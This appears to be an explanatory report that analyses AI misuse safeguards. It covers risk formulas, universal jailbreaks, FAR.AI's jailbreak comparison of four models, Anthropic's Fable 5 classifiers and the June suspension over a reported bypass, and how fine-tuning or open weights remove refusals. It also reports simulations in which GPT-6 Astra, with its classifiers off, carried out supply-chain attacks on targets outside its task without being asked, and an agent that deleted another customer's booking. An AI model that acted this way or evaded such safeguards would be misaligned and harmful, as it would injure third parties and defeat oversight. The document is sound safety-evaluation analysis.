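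To take an example with invented numbers, suppose 20 people a year seriously try to use a product to make a biological weapon. Blocking stops all but 5% of them, monitoring catches half of the rest in time, and the model's help adds 2 percentage points to a person's chance of success. The expected number of extra attacks is then 20 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 a year, or one every 100 years. Without safeguards, it would be 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 a year, or two every five years.

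Trust-based access lowers N, robustness lowers b, and monitoring raises m. OpenAI counts automatic blocking by classifiers as monitoring, but in the formula it affects b. None of these safeguards changes d, which depends on the model and on what attackers could do without it. N and d are the hardest values to estimate, because serious attempts at mass murder are rare and nobody can run a realistic trial of one.

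If the developer estimates 0.01 attacks a year and the average attack would kill 5,000 people, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year. To decide whether to release the product, the developer still has to compare that toll with a limit it set in advance.

The share b refers to whole attempts, and it can differ greatly from the share of individual requests that a classifier misses. If each rewording of a blocked request has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that tests in late 2026 by Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. But making a weapon might take dozens of answers, and an attacker who has to struggle for each one may give up or lose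 the account.

### When one bypass works for everyone

With a universal jailbreak, an attacker doesn't need a new way past the safeguards for each request, because the same method works on most or all requests in a dangerous field. If somebody posts one online, it can work for every attacker.

In the example, a shared bypass would raise b to 100%. The expected number of extra attacks would then rise from 0.01 to 0.2 a year, 20 times the developer's estimate. The safeguards would prevent about half as many attacks as before, all through monitoring, which still catches half of the attackers. If the company uses the same classifier to block requests and to alert its investigators, the bypass may defeat both. If it does, m falls to zero and the expected number rises to 0.4 a year, the same as with no safeguards.

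The developer's average block rate may not reflect this, since the company measured the rate before anyone had found the bypass. How long the bypass stays open can matter more than the average. The table leaves the other values unchanged and assumes that monitoring still works.

| Attempts that normally get past (b) | How long a shared bypass stays open | Extra attacks that year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never | 0.010 |
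| 5% | One day | 0.011 |
| 5% | One month | 0.026 |
| 1% | One month | 0.019 |
| 5% | All year | 0.200 |

If the bypass stays open for a month, cutting the normal failure rate from 5% to 1% reduces the risk by about 28%. Fixing the bypass within a day instead reduces the risk by about 59%. The benefit of a fast fix is probably larger, because a published bypass might attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

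Safeguards can also fail together within a single product. Two classifiers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. Adding a second classifier trained on the same examples may therefore add little protection. A developer needs to attack all the layers together to measure how many attacks get through.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. If a fix takes too long, the company can restrict access. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it suspended Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak (Center for AI Safety, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*).

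### The safety case for safeguards

AISI has set out how a developer should put such an argument together. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the planned safeguards, including those that stop people with access from misusing the system, those that keep attackers out and those that keep the others effective.
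3. Collect evidence that they work, and have outsiders gather or check some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and preferably let others criticise the reasoning.

The principles do not cover protecting the model from theft. They also let the developer set the requirement, so a company could follow every step and still accept high risk.

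*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows what a full argument might look like for an imaginary company. The company has found that its model could give dangerous help, so it must show that its safeguards keep expected harm below a fixed threshold. The attackers in the example have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.

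Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. The company then pays a red team to get answers to them from the protected model. The company grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. The result is a curve for each tester that relates the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

Constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks, so the company tests the bans separately. It tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. Another team estimates that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

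Clymer and colleagues use these curves to calculate how much risk the product adds. They write the risk as

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage that a successful attempt does, p(t) is the chance of success after an attacker has spent time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The company works this out for a world without the product and for a world with the protected product, and the difference is the risk that the product adds.

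In this calculation, safeguards delay an attacker. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use two a day, which takes 30 days with an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards takes another 90 days, the attacker needs 120 days to reach the same chance of success, and many would give up before then. Counting the delay is more realistic than treating every attempt as either blocked or not, and it is a reason to measure how long testers take to evade the safeguards.

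The company also promises to keep testing after release and to correct the product within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the threshold. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated many deployments in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared. The risk didn't cross the threshold for three months, because attackers needed time to make progress. In that case, a month is fast enough even if the company can't repair the safeguards and has to restrict access.

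The three-month figure comes from example values, so it isn't evidence about any real product. The simulation also assumes the jailbreak doesn't increase the number of attempts, which may be too optimistic. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They say the argument is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few requests or can do the damage within days, and they leave those cases open. Some cyberattacks could be that fast, so the approach seems better suited to biological weapons than to hacking.

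The promise to keep testing also distinguishes this safety case from an older kind. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that in fields such as aerospace and nuclear power, the safety argument stays largely fixed after engineers validate the design, until the design changes. An AI safeguard can weaken without any change to the product, because someone outside the company has learned how to beat it.

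### The first releases that depended on safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, a set of stronger security and deployment safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month with classifiers designed to stop universal jailbreaks, and that OpenAI followed in July with several layers of safeguards on ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for its users. Both companies were early to argue that safeguards, rather than a lack of dangerous capabilities, made a release acceptable.

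FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that its researchers found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of Opus 4 and GPT-5, including those against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. They worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to reduce the risks.

Davies reports similar results from AISI in *State of Jailbreaks*. His team broke every system it tested, but the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Differences in general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted, and Davies attributes the improvement to engineering work on the safeguards. Companies therefore probably can't rely on greater capability alone to make their models harder to jailbreak.

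Seven hours isn't long for someone planning mass murder, but Davies's team does this professionally. A novice would probably need longer and might lose several accounts. A company in this position can't honestly claim that nobody will get through, so its case for release has to rest on how many people will get through and how soon it will notice them.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under the same conditions. Timm and colleagues combined 67 known building blocks for jailbreaks into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. Their test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field.

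Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the researchers started with 8 requests from each field and dropped any attack that failed on more than half of them. They tested the remaining attacks on another 24 requests and ran only those that passed again on the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
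|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing the models than as real prices. For Fable 5 and Sol, the figure is a statistical lower limit. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result. It says $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every field, but in the full report an attack needed to work in only one field.

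A test with zero successes can still miss attacks that work. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Timm and colleagues estimate that their building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. If their sample was representative, some 300,000 working combinations could exist even though the test found none. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are often more powerful. The result does show that the two models resist a low-effort search that quickly succeeds against the other two.

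The automated grading erred mostly by overlooking successful attacks. People checked 600 responses by hand and found that the software had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. In biology the software missed a third of the successes, which makes Grok 4.5's score of zero in that field weaker evidence than it appears. Missed jailbreaks are less of a worry for the two strongest companies, because a hand check of 100 responses from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, found no real jailbreaks.

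The comparison mostly concerns b. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant but didn't test whether they were correct or how much they would help an attacker, as estimating d would require. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that jailbreaks differ in severity and that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety. His objection is fair, and Timm and colleagues plan to add more capability tests, but it doesn't explain why the same attacks failed on two other models. Those models' developers use publicly described defences, so Google and xAI could adopt similar ones.

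### When a rival releases without safeguards

An attacker blocked by Sol's safeguards can try Grok, so one company's safeguards may reduce risk less when another's are weak. This is the reason for the provision that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements after a rival's release.

Each of the 20 attackers in the earlier example has, say, a 1% chance of success without AI and a 3% chance with the model's help. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, anyone the first company blocks can use that one instead, so all 20 have a 3% chance whatever the first company does. On this reasoning, it is a waste for the first company to keep its safeguards at full strength, because they now prevent almost nothing but still turn away honest researchers and cost money to run.

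But every company can reason the same way. Once two unprotected models are on the market, each developer can say that its own model adds no risk because the other is available, even though together they make 0.4 extra attacks a year possible. The rival might also repair its safeguards or withdraw its model. If the first company had lowered its protection by then, its model could become the easiest to misuse.

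OpenAI answers with the conditions it attaches to the provision. It says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom. It would also have to rigorously confirm the rival's release and share information to support the comparison. Announcing the change would let governments and customers object.

These conditions rule out lowering safeguards to the rival's level, but they still allow a large drop. If the rival blocks nothing, a company that used to stop 95% of attempts could stop 10% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the requirement not to increase the overall risk meaningfully would prevent this. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement, which is easiest to meet when a dangerous rival model is already available, and that is when the provision applies. The provision also has no rule for restoring the safeguards once the rival has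 improved. Adding one would answer part of the objection with little downside.

FAR.AI's results alone wouldn't allow OpenAI to invoke the provision. They show that two rivals' safeguards fail easily, but OpenAI would also have to establish that the rivals' models had reached High or Critical capability, which the tests didn't measure. Sol's result suggests that, as of July 2026, OpenAI had not let its safeguards fall to the level of the weaker two.

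## How were Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra judged with and without safeguards?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small number of vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software. This resembles the earlier invented example, in which the public used the model through a classifier and a security firm's vetted staff used it without one.

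### Classifiers and fallback

Fable 5's new classifiers look for four kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier language model development, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Anthropic says the cybersecurity check has two stages. A probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model. Whether the conversation is blocked depends on both results.

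Anthropic handles flagged requests differently in its apps and its API. In the apps, a flagged request goes automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user gets a notice. Through the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Developers can retry with another model or turn on automatic fallback.

In its launch post, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. An individual customer's rate could have been very different, since a biologist, for example, might have triggered the fallback repeatedly.

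Fable 5's original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), described a safeguard that would make the model less effective at frontier AI development without telling the user. The methods included altering the prompt and adjusting a small part of the model's parameters. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced this with a visible fallback. With the hidden version, outside testers could not have known whether a weak answer came from a lack of skill or from the safeguard.

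### Which product each test used

Anthropic chose the version to test according to what it wanted to find out.

| Assessment | Version tested | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | Mythos 5 with safeguards off | Shows what the model can do and what vetted partners can get |
| Expert red teaming and uplift trials in biology and chemistry; automated tests about known biological weapons | An earlier helpful-only variant | Refusals could have hidden the model's ability |
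| Automated tests about novel biological weapons; a planning exercise for biologists | Final Mythos 5 | Refusals were unlikely to lower the results |
| Resistance to cyber jailbreaks | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | An attacker would have to get past these safeguards |
| Ordinary harmful requests | Both products | Mythos 5 gives the more cautious picture, Fable 5 the customer's experience |

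Anthropic didn't directly compare the helpful-only variant with the final Mythos 5, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. On a small fraction of the biology tasks, the variant sometimes refused or underperformed, but Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions.

### The cyber scores

| Test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
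| ExploitBench: share of the stages of an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw and gained at least some control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The system card has no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. Fable 5's classifiers fired consistently on these tests, flagging 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, so Anthropic concluded that it would do about as well as Opus 4.8, which handles flagged requests. For the launch post, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests instead of passing them on, and it made no progress on the tests. The same product would therefore score about 9% on the Firefox test with fallback and zero without it. With fallback, its safety depends on how dangerous Opus 4.8 is.

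On ExploitBench, the classifiers raised flags after an average of 27 turns, in attempts that could last 300. The stronger model handled the turns before the flag, so the two models together could in principle beat Opus 4.8 alone. The lack of progress in blocking mode suggests that those early turns contributed little. But nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in these runs.

The fallback weakens some abilities much more than others. Opus 4.8 is almost 80 points behind Mythos 5 at writing Firefox exploits, but less than 6 points behind at reproducing known flaws. Getting past Fable 5's classifiers therefore helps someone much less with finding flaws than with writing exploits.

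AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated networks with no staff defending them. According to its account in the system card, the model completed an attack on one company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It failed against a similar network with basic defences, which no model had successfully attacked, and against an industrial control system, which an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had successfully attacked in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly protected networks once it was inside them.

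Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, which covers models that give useful technical help but still need people to complete large operations. It added the classifiers anyway because the scores were so high. A company that relied on the tier alone might have released the model to everyone without classifiers.

### The biological and chemical judgement

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It judges that the model has not reached CB-2, but says this judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models.

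The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the general microbiologists' teams did better than all three specialists' teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

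The exercise is weak evidence that Mythos 5 cancels out specialist knowledge, because it had only six teams. If specialist knowledge made no difference, the best two teams would both be general ones 20% of the time (3/6 × 2/5). If specialists still had a modest advantage, that result would be less likely but quite possible.

The evidence against CB-2 came mostly from experts who worked with the model. They found that it rarely produced new ideas they considered good, tended to produce complicated designs, and sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic also could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

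Anthropic thinks that Claude Fable 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so it added classifiers that pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The classifiers would not help if a state stole the model's weights, and Anthropic thinks a determined and sophisticated state would have a significant chance of stealing them. Anthropic rates the overall risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

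### Attacks on the safeguards

Most of the published attacks targeted the cyber safeguards. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards and found two jailbreaks, each for a single task. A private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. The contestants had no API access and could not rewind a conversation after a block, so a real attacker would have more methods available.

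Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards.

AISI's staff got further, finding a jailbreak within a few hours that produced answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably a whole one. They were still testing when Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand top experts for several days. It also began keeping all traffic to the two products for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

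### The June suspension

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either product, in any country. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both products for everyone.

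The government's reasons are known mainly from letters that journalists saw. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the order in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's copy of the letter, he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond the laws he cited. He seems to have given no evidence that the risk had increased.

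Anthropic was the first to attribute the order to a jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the company wrote that officials had verbally described a possible bypass, which essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that recalling products for this reason would stop essentially all new releases by leading companies. CyberScoop also reports that the administration became alarmed after Amazon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5's cyber capabilities.

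More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result is consistent with the small gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on CyberGym.

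On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners and kept the right to change the licence rules. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

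By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

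### What each side was judging

Anthropic was judging a product, specifically how much one bypass added to what people could already do. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a margin around the dangerous ones. Anthropic says the bypass let through only requests in this margin. In the residual-risk formula, the bypass raised b only for requests where d was close to zero.

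The government's order treated the two products alike, even though Mythos 5 lacked the cyber safeguards that someone had reportedly bypassed on Fable 5. It applied to people according to their nationality, whatever they asked the model to do. The order therefore looks more like a judgement about the model's underlying ability and who might gain access to it than about its safeguards. A foreign intelligence service has the staff and time to search for a bypass, so a safeguard that stops ordinary criminals may not reassure a government worried about spies.

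The order in which access was restored supports this reading. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but access to it returned first, for known organisations in the United States. The safeguards Lutnick mentioned were therefore probably controls on who could use it. Access to Fable 5 returned only after Anthropic had improved a classifier, so by then the government seems to have taken the product's own safeguards into account. The reported letters do not explain the order, so these conclusions are inferences.

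The two sides could agree about the Amazon report and still disagree about the release, because it is unclear whether a narrow bypass is a sign of a broader one. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, and AISI's experts had made progress towards one in days. But every protected model has narrow jailbreaks, so finding another is little evidence of when a universal one will appear. Anthropic has the better argument about this bypass, but that argument doesn't fully address the worry about what a patient state could find next.

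Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring each jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. With a shared scale, a company and a government would be measuring the same thing even if they disagreed on the score.

It is also unclear whether export law can apply to a hosted product. Export-control experts told Reuters that the rules don't cover remote access, which is how customers use these models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply the controls both to models and to providing access to them.

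### What changed with Fable 5.1

In August, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks, with the largest benefit for everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, but they now go to the newer Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. The help available after a block therefore changed even though Fable 5's weights did not. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5, but a company that upgrades its fallback model still has to test it for dangerous abilities, because blocked users will receive its answers.

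Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. They are again one model with two levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Mythos 5.1 has the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company has released, but Anthropic still places it in the lower cyber tier and below the next threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, much the same activity that led to the June dispute. Requests to write exploits or test a network's defences by attacking it still go to an Opus model. The new boundary is consistent with the earlier scores, in which the stronger model had its smallest advantage at finding vulnerabilities.

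The safeguards still reduce performance for honest users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of ordinary coding work, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The difference is probably due mostly to classifiers handing some tasks to a weaker model.

### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

OpenAI also rates a model separately from what the public can access. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

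OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical, first to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities. The Critical rating describes what those testers can use, while the risk from the public version depends on how well its refusals and classifiers work. OpenAI and Anthropic define their risk levels differently, so the rating doesn't show that Astra is more dangerous than Mythos 5, which Anthropic put in its lower tier.

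TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports AISI's results for a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are part of the product, switched off. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on, so that it harms them too. In simulation, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, against targets outside its assignment and without anyone asking it to, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

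The test shows that the Astra system could carry out the attack under those conditions and sometimes did so on its own initiative. The test therefore measured propensity as well as capability. Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's, which is a good reason to watch Astra closely wherever it runs without classifiers. Vetted security staff and OpenAI's own researchers may use it without them.

The 29.2% attack rate comes from a simulation without the classifiers, so it does not estimate how often the public product would attack someone. If the classifiers stopped 95% of these attacks, the rate in the same simulation would fall to about 1.5%, and if they stopped half, it would be about 15%. Classifiers that look for malicious requests might miss these attacks, because the user's request was not malicious and the harmful step came later. The released version may also behave differently from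 the one AISI tested, and real customers may rarely give it tasks that offer an opportunity to attack. Running the same tasks on the released version with its classifiers on would show the public product's attack rate in the simulation, and records of real use would help show how often such opportunities arise.

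## How does risk change between an API, an agent and open weights?

OpenAI can run Astra with classifiers for the public and without them for vetted testers because Astra runs on computers that OpenAI controls. If the company published the weights, anyone with enough hardware could run Astra without the classifiers. Even without the weights, a customer who can train a model further, or let it spend money, can do more harm than one who can only type questions into a website.

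### Five ways to supply one model

The simplest channel is a chat product, an app or website where people type to the model. An API lets a customer's own software send requests to the model, so the customer can write the standing instructions that precede each conversation, build a scaffold and try thousands of prompts automatically. Some developers also offer fine-tuning through the API. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them and runs it on its own servers. An agent acts through tools and has permission to use resources such as files, email or a company's servers. With open weights, people download the model and run it themselves.

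| Channel | Safeguards that survive | What the user can alter | What the developer can see | Can the developer reverse the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, bans | The prompts | Whole conversations | Yes, by switching it off |
| API | The same, though a customer's app may hide who the final user is | Prompts, standing instructions, scaffold, number of attempts | Requests and answers, but often not what happens to the answers | Yes |
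| API with fine-tuning | Classifiers, monitoring and bans; refusal training may not survive | All of the above, and the weights of a private copy | Training examples, requests and answers | Yes, including the private copies |
| Agent with tools and permissions | The same as for the API, plus limits on permissions and requests for approval | Tools, permissions, and the data the agent reads | Actions that pass through its servers, but often not their effects elsewhere | Access, yes; completed actions, often not |
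| Open weights | Refusal training until someone removes it, and gaps in knowledge left by filtered training data | Everything | Almost nothing | No |

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals because it changes the weights that produce them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its fine-tuning API, using only ten harmful examples and spending less than $0.20. The model is now very old, but the developer is still in much the same position. It can screen the uploaded examples and keep running its classifiers on the fine-tuned model, so an attacker who has trained the refusals away still has to get past the other safeguards.

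Some people use open weights through a hosting company, which can still supervise them by adding its own classifiers and closing accounts. But an attacker can look for a host that does neither, or rent hardware and run the model privately.

### The same formula in each channel

The table applies the earlier residual-risk formula, N × b × (1 − m) × d, to each channel. It keeps N at 20 serious attempts a year and varies the other terms. All the values are invented.

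| Channel | Get past blocking (b) | Caught in time (m) | Added chance of success (d) | Extra attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | 5% | 50% | 2 points | 0.01 |
| API | 10% | 50% | 2 points | 0.02 |
| API with fine-tuning | 30% | 50% | 2 points | 0.06 |
| Agent with tools | 5% | 50% | 8 points | 0.04 |
| Open weights | 100% | 0% | 2 points | 0.40 |

An API makes it easier to test many rewordings of a blocked request, so b is higher than for the chat product. With fine-tuning, b is higher still, because only the classifiers block requests. The agent has the same safeguards as the chat product but gives more help. Tools quadrupled the success rate in the invented network attack, from 12 to 48 in 100, and the table is based on the assumption that they quadruple d as well.

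With open weights, the developer's blocking and monitoring no longer apply, so the figure returns to 0.4 a year, as for a product without safeguards. In effect, every attacker has a universal jailbreak that the developer can never fix. Attackers can also add tools, which would raise the figure to 1.6 a year if d matched the agent's value.

The developer can't recall the weights either. If all the safeguards on the chat product failed and the developer switched it off after a month, the expected number of extra attacks would be about 0.03. Open weights, at 0.4 expected extra attacks a year, would add 2 over five years.

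These figures assume that every attacker can remove the refusals. They don't all need the skill to do it themselves, because once one skilled person has shared an altered copy, the others can download it. Hardware is more of an obstacle, since the largest open models have well over a trillion parameters, and a novice may not know how to run one. The value of d may fall over the years as defenders repair weaknesses. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data also lowers d, and it is one of the few safeguards that can still help after a model is downloaded.

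### Harm from agents without a malicious user

The agent's figure of 0.04 includes only intentional attacks. The man on the gym waitlist was not an attacker, and refusals or identity checks aimed at criminals would not have stopped his agent from removing another customer's booking.

This kind of harm needs a different calculation. Let T be the number of tasks that agents carry out in a year, u the chance that an agent attempts a seriously harmful action that nobody requested, and s the share of those actions that permissions, approvals and monitors stop. The expected number of harmful actions is

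T × u × (1 − s).

If an agent does 10 million tasks a year, has a one-in-a-million chance of misbehaving on each, and has safeguards that stop 90% of the misbehavior, the expected number of accidents is one a year. It would be a mistake to add this to the 0.04, because deleting a company's files is much less serious than an attack with a biological weapon. But an agent that almost never misbehaves can still cause regular accidents if enough people use it, and AISI's simulations with Astra suggest that u can be far higher in situations that offer an opportunity to attack.

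The most useful safeguard is the agent's permissions, which the customer often controls. An agent that can read a database but not write to it can't delete anything in it, however poor its judgement. If the agent needs to delete files, a company can require approval first or keep a copy for a month so that the deletion can be undone.

Tools can also affect the rating of the model itself. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, one way to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity depends on what a "tool-augmented model" can do. In biology, a model can reach Critical if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. A test without laboratory equipment might therefore miss an ability that matters once a customer connects the model to a robot.

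OpenAI also studies long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. If a model with this ability is also High or Critical in one of the main risk categories, the framework calls for a report on safeguards against a misaligned model. Safeguards against malicious users would not be enough, because the danger could come from the agent itself.

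### When a new channel requires a new assessment

Under OpenAI's framework, a model needs a new assessment if enabling fine-tuning, releasing its weights or adding significant new features means its old Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies.

Which report is out of date depends on the change. A new browser tool might let the model complete tasks it failed before, so the Capabilities Report needs new tests. Fine-tuning can affect both reports, since a customer might train the model to stop refusing and to do better at a dangerous task. Releasing the weights affects both for the same reason, and also lets people run the model without the safeguards on the company's servers.

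The rule leaves OpenAI to judge whether a feature is significant and whether an old report still "reasonably" applies. OpenAI could make that judgement less arbitrary by recording the values of N, b, m and d that the report assumed. It would then have to reassess the product if a new feature could change any of them by more than a set amount. For example, a new colour scheme would not require reassessment, but permission to run code on a customer's servers probably would.

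### gpt-oss and Mistral Large 4

Before OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers acted as a well-equipped attacker and trained the larger model to stop refusing and to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They gave it web browsing during the biology training and trained it to solve hacking challenges as an agent. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both fields. It might have slightly increased what was possible in biology with open models, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI concluded that it could release the weights. This test was much more relevant than measuring how often the original model refused, although another team might have found a better training method.

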